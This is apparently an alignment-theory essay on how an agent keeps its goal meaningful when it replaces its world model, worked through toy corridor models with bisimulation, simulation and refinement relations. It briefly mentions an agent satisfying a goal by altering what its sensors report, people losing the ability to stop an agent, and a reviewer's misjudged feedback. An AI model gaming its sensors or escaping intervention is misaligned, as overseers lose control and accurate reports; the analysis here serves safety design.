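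The readings rule out an exact fit in the other half of the cost, although rank does not. They require both maps to send ends to ends and inner cells to inner cells. A move left from cell 2 of C4 leads to the left end, so ψ must send cell 2 to cell 2 of C5 and, likewise, cell 3 to cell 4. A move right from cell 2 of C5 leads to the middle cell, so φ must send the middle cell to cell 3 of C4. But a move left from cell 4 of C5 also leads to the middle cell, and this move requires φ to send it to cell 2.

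De Blanc explains bisimulation as meaning that "either model may be used to simulate the other". As a definition, this describes mutual simulation, which is in general weaker than bisimulation. But the two coincide in his models because each state has only one distribution per action.

His cost also differs from simulation because the agent translates back after every move. Suppose the agent can only move right, the old model is C4, and the new one is the corridor with a single sticky middle cell. φ sends the sticky cell to cell 2, ψ sends cells 2 and 3 to the sticky cell, and both maps send each end to the corresponding end. Moving right from the sticky cell changes nothing, and C4 predicts this correctly because cell 2 leads to cell 3, which ψ sends back to the sticky cell. Every term for predicting the new model is zero. Yet C4 does not simulate the sticky corridor, because three moves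 right from the left end reach the right end in C4 but never do in the sticky corridor.

The other half of the cost detects this error, and if the whole cost is zero, no such error is possible. Let P = φψ be the round trip from the old model to the new one and back. Zero cost implies A₀P = A₀ and PT₀(a)P = T₀(a). Let v be a row that gives, for each old state, the probability of some later reading, and suppose the round trip leaves it unchanged, so that vP = v. Then it also leaves the prediction from one move earlier unchanged:

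vT₀(a)P = vPT₀(a)P = vT₀(a).

Since this is true of A₀, it is true after any number of moves. The two models therefore give every reading the same probability after every sequence of moves.

### What the reverse map adds

The agent needs only φ to compute its new utilities, so we could drop ψ and require only that φT₁(a) = T₀(a)φ and A₀φ = A₁. The first equation means that translating before a move gives the same result as translating after it.

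This can go badly wrong if the readings are uninformative. Suppose the agent can only move right and has no sensor. Then φ can send every cell of C5 to the right end of C4, where a further move right changes nothing. The equations hold exactly, and the agent concludes from any cell that it has already reached its goal. The reverse terms exclude this φ, because with it every prediction that C5 makes about C4 would be "right end". ψ thus prevents φ from ignoring most of the old model. A sensor that identifies the ends would also exclude this φ.

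For other kinds of model, too, the reverse map is needed only for a supplementary purpose. Wentworth and Lorell guarantee that the old concept is a function of the new one, which is the direction needed to carry over a utility. Their example is a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips, where the median of a batch shows which side came up more often. Unless the bias is close to one half, both batches almost certainly have the same median, so the bias nearly determines it. A goal about which side is more common therefore carries over from a model with the median to one with the bias. A goal about the exact bias would not carry over the other way, because the median does not determine it. Each concept is a function of the other only if both meet the theorem's conditions.

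*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies how to infer a person's values from feedback on an AI system when the person may misjudge what the system did. For example, a reviewer who misses a security hole in some code may give feedback consistent with liking security holes. The paper's models describe behaviour by a list of features and add up the value of each. One model covers another if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the other can. A linear map from the covering model's features to the other's is enough for this, provided it also translates the person's beliefs.

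A covering model can provably leave more value functions consistent with the feedback than the model it covers, but the ambiguity is the same if each model covers the other. If the feedback determines the right values in the covering model, covering in one direction is enough.

### The case for each demand

Few writers argue explicitly for one direction. The blog post *technical model refinement formalism* comes close by requiring a map from some or all of the new model's situations onto all of the old model's. The new model then covers everything the old one described and may add situations with no counterpart. This condition applies only to situations and does not require steps to match.

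The designer's choice of relation should not determine what the agent believes. If the evidence favours C5 over C4, the agent should adopt C5 even though every check between them fails. The designer uses the relation to work out which old conclusions about the goal still hold and which need a new proof.

When a goal sets limits, it is natural to require that the old model simulate the new one. Guarantees about all behaviours and worst-case utilities then carry over, as when an agent moves from C3 to C5. However, the agent may lose abilities, and two extreme cases meet the requirement trivially. In one, the old model permits everything. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe such a model, with a state for every combination of facts and a step from each state to every state. Every model refines it, so an agent that starts with it can adopt any successor. This does little harm, because the old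 model guaranteed almost nothing.

The other extreme is a successor in which nothing happens. Every old model with the same labels simulates it. This successor is worse because the agent keeps all its safety guarantees but can no longer do anything. A rule against dead ends would exclude it, but would still allow the sticky corridor as a successor to C3.

Requiring the new model to simulate the old one preserves the old model's possibilities instead. This suits an agent that keeps discovering options, such as the hatch in cell 3. But the agent can also discover dangers, and the requirement doesn't limit how many the new model adds. For example, a new model in which every action may lead to any state simulates every old model with the same labels and actions. New states such as the loft may also have no counterpart in the old model, which leaves the old utility function undefined on them.

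If a designer requires simulation in both directions, the best and worst values of any path utility are the same in the two models, so an agent that plans only for those extremes loses nothing. However, C3+, the version in which the agent may get stuck, still qualifies as a successor to C3. The requirement also excludes any new model that corrects a prediction, because a correction changes which traces are possible.

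Bisimulation closes the gap that C3+ exploits, but it too excludes every correction. De Blanc anticipates a similar objection to his own requirement for identical models, that an agent has no reason to change to a model that is the same as its old one. Bisimulation is less restrictive, because the new model can have more states and describe things the old one had no terms for, as long as it behaves the same in the old terms. It is therefore reasonable to require bisimulation when an agent has learned something its goal does not refer to.

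Alternating simulation of the old model by the new one fits goals that the agent must be able to bring about. But the designer has to specify who controls each choice, and other people may lose the ability to stop the agent.

*Cartesian Frames* (2021) uses the same pattern for a single decision. A frame lists the agent's options, the environment's options and the outcome of each pair. A morphism from one frame to another maps the agent's options forward and the environment's options backward, so that matching choices have the same outcome. If the first frame is the old model and the second is the new one, every agent option in the old model has a replacement in the new one, and every environment option in the new model corresponds to one in the old. This is slightly stricter than one round of alternating simulation, because the matching environment option cannot depend on the agent's choice.

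The choice between these demands depends mainly on which mistake would be worse. An unexpected new behaviour is the danger when a goal limits the agent, such as staying out of the kitchen, while a missing ability is the danger when the agent has to achieve something. Many real goals have both parts, and a designer can check each with its own relation.

### When the new model contradicts the old one

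Neither C4 nor C5 simulates the other, so the agent can't use a simulation between them to carry its goal across. But C3 simulates both, and the agent can restate its goal there. Let f map the cells of C4 to the states of C3, and let g do the same for C5. If U is the agent's utility on C4, we look for a utility V on C3 with V(f(s)) = U(s) for every cell s of C4, and then give each cell s′ of C5 the utility V(g(s′)). Such a V exists exactly when U gives the same value to any two cells that f maps to the same state.

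For the goal of standing at the right end, V is 1 at "right end" and 0 elsewhere, so the right end of C5 gets utility 1. This matches de Blanc's answer and requires no search. For the goal of standing in cell 3 of C4, no V exists, because f merges cells 2 and 3 and only cell 3 has value.

A common coarser model always exists, so its existence alone is not enough to carry a goal across. Placing C4 and C5 side by side gives a single model that simulates both, but it has two right ends, and the old utility covers only the one from C4. C3 is useful because it merges the states that the goal should treat alike.

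C3 loses a lot, including guarantees that C4 and C5 share. One of these is that an agent that always moves right reaches the right end. The agent should therefore use C3 only to determine what its goal means, and plan in C5.

A more detailed common model sometimes loses less. Let W have five states: the two ends, a state L for the inner cell next to the left end, a state R for the inner cell next to the right end, and a state B for a cell between them. A move right from L leads to R, as in C4, or to B, as in C5. A move right from B leads to R, and one from R leads to the right end. Moves left mirror these. In W, an agent that always moves right from the left end reaches the right end after three or four moves. Because W simulates both corridors, this guarantee holds in both.

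W also translates the goal of standing in cell 3 of C4 into C5. Cell 3 becomes R, which is cell 4 of C5. But we could equally build a common model that counts cells from the left end, and the goal would then mean cell 3 of C5. The choice depends on what the designer wanted, which neither corridor determines.

W's extra detail makes it fit fewer corridors. In a six-cell corridor, a move can lead from one in-between cell to another, and W has no such step. C3 simulates every longer corridor too, so a goal restated in C3 will remain usable in more cases where the corridor isn't as expected.

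### New distinctions inside one old state

When an agent moves from C3 to C5, "middle" in C3 corresponds to three cells in C5. If the agent composes its old utility with the map to C3, all three cells get the same value, but it is unclear whether they should.

The *technical model refinement formalism* defines a "refactoring" of a reward function so that a new situation with an old counterpart gets the counterpart's reward. Only the rewards of situations without a counterpart are left open, and the reward function "splinters" if there is no single natural way to extend it to them. In the corridor with the hatch, the three inner cells would keep the reward of "middle", and the reward of the loft would be open.

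The best argument for this rule is that the old goal gives no reason to prefer any of the three cells, so an agent that preferred one would be adding to its goal. The rule also keeps path utilities within their old bounds when the new model refines the old one.

On the other hand, the designer may have valued "middle" because of an assumption that is true of only some cells. Suppose the middle of the corridor had a high utility because it was dry, and the new model includes a leaking pipe above cell 3. An agent that treats the three cells alike may wait under the pipe, where it meets the stated goal but doesn't stay dry. The blog post mentions a similar case in which happiness and smiling do not coincide.

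Lang and Forré give an example in which an agent benefits from being able to assume that new distinctions are irrelevant. A hand and a button each occupy one of four squares in a grid, which gives 16 states. The person's concepts do not distinguish symmetric states, but a more detailed model does. If that model requires symmetric states to have equal rewards, the feedback fully determines the person's values. Without that requirement, the feedback leaves them ambiguous.

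Equal values are therefore a sensible default, but the agent should record which distinctions are new. It can then check whether its best plan depends on which of the three cells the designer would have preferred, and ask about that preference only if it does.

### Chains of successors

When an agent changes its model many times, the guarantees that carry over in one direction are sure to last only if every change follows ≼ in that direction. For example, suppose an agent moves from C4 to C3 and then to C5. Each step is between related models, but C4 and C5 are unrelated. Of the agent's guarantees about all behaviours, only those it can prove in C3 are sure to hold in C5.

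Piribauer and Zschuppe ask how verdicts can change as an agent or an engineer keeps refining. In their definition, a refinement splits the states of the looser model and may have no dead ends. Every step of the looser model must come from some step of the refinement, although that step may start in a state the system can never reach. They sort goals by how their truth can change:

- A *button* stays true once it is true, and some further refinement can always make it true.
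- A *switch* can always become true and always become false again.
- A *decision* is a pair of incompatible goals, each of which stays true once it is true. Further refinement can always settle the pair one way or the other.

Refining a model can change a universal goal only from false to true, and an existential goal only from true to false. If C5 is the real corridor, the universal goal "no path from the left end reaches the right end before the fourth move" is false in C3 and true in C5. Because C5 refines every abstraction of itself, any of those abstractions can be refined until the goal is true, and further refinement keeps it true. A goal with this property is called a button.

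Suppose the agent starts at the left end of C3 and can only move right. "It always reaches the right end eventually" and "it never reaches the right end" are both universal claims, and both are false in C3. The first becomes permanently true in C5. The second becomes permanently true in the sticky corridor, with some unreachable states added to supply the missing steps. Two agents that start from the same model can therefore reach opposite verdicts through legitimate refinements.

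This can't happen if all the models are abstractions of one fixed system. Any two of them then have a common refinement, so if one line of successors permanently settles a goal as true, every other line can still reach a model in which it is true. Similarly, if one refinement permanently settles one goal and another refinement permanently settles a second, some later model settles both. To rely on this, the agent has to assume that every model it adopts is a correct abstraction of the same world, and C4 was not one if the corridor has five cells.

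Even then, the verdicts may not settle. Piribauer and Zschuppe construct an infinite system with switches, so an agent that only uses finite abstractions of it could see some verdicts change back and forth without end. They also find that, for some systems, goals expressible in CTL obey no general laws beyond those that arbitrary properties obey. A designer therefore can't expect a general rule to predict how the verdicts on goals that mix ∀ and ∃ will change.

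Van Ditmarsch and colleagues let a refinement remove all of a model's steps. Any two refinements of a model then have a common refinement, but only for the trivial reason that both can be reduced to the model without steps. The researchers also point out that there are far more ways to become less informed than more informed. An announcement turns a model into one new model, but many earlier models could have led to that result. So an agent that has to drop detail has many coarser models to choose from, and should choose one that keeps the distinctions in its goal.

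Approximate maps can also make the goal drift. Suppose the agent's goal is cell 3 of C4, and the agent switches to C5 and back using the best maps that de Blanc found. Cell 3 then has a utility of about 0.86 instead of 1, and cell 2 now has 0.13. After five round trips, the values are about 0.58 and 0.37, even though the agent is using the model it started with. The goal of standing at the right end does not drift, because both maps match the ends.

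An agent can avoid this by always translating from the original goal, not from the latest translation. De Blanc similarly suggests that the programmer define the utility on one model and a program translate it to all the others before anyone turns the agent on. He warns that his method is too slow for large models.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes another way to avoid depending on the previous model. The designer writes specifications, such as a person's name, address and picture, and the agent matches them to structures in whatever model it has learned. It can repeat the match each time the model changes. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard prefers this to a goal about observations alone, which an agent could satisfy by altering what its sensors report. For the same reason, if the goal is to be at the right end, the state label should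 stand for being there rather than for the sensor reading.

### From the goal to the relation

A designer can now choose a relation in four steps.

1. List the terms that the goal uses, and decide which states of the new model they apply to. If the new model has a map to the old one that respects these terms, use it. If the models contradict each other, look for a common coarser model that keeps the distinctions in the goal. If none does, someone has to decide what the goal means.
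2. Split the goal into parts, such as a limit and an achievement, and find each part in the table below.
3. Run the check for that part, with the terms of the goal as state labels.
4. If the check fails, test the goal in the new model directly. A failed check means only that the old proof or plan no longer counts as evidence.

| What has to survive | Relation to require |
|---|---|
| The values of single states | a map from the new model to the old that respects the goal's terms |
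| A guarantee about all behaviours | the old model simulates the new one; for "eventually", the new model must also have no new dead ends |
| A fixed plan that is sure to work | the old model ready-simulates the new one |
| One action that must stay available | the new model modally refines the old one, with that action as a must step |
| The possibility of success | the new model simulates the old one |
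| Success that always remains possible | bisimulation, or modal refinement if the old model guarantees the goal through its must steps |
| The agent's power to bring about success | alternating simulation of the old model by the new one |
| Someone else's power to intervene | the same relation, with that person as the protected player |
| Secrecy | equal sets of traces, or a stricter secrecy goal that survives the removal of traces |
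| An exact expected utility | bisimulation between models with probabilities |
| A limit or target with some tolerance | approximate simulation in the direction for the exact goal, with a safety margin |

When the agent discovers a fifth cell, the first step leads to C3, which gives the right end of C5 its utility. The old plan, to move right three times, fails its check, so the agent tests it in C5 and adds a fourth move.
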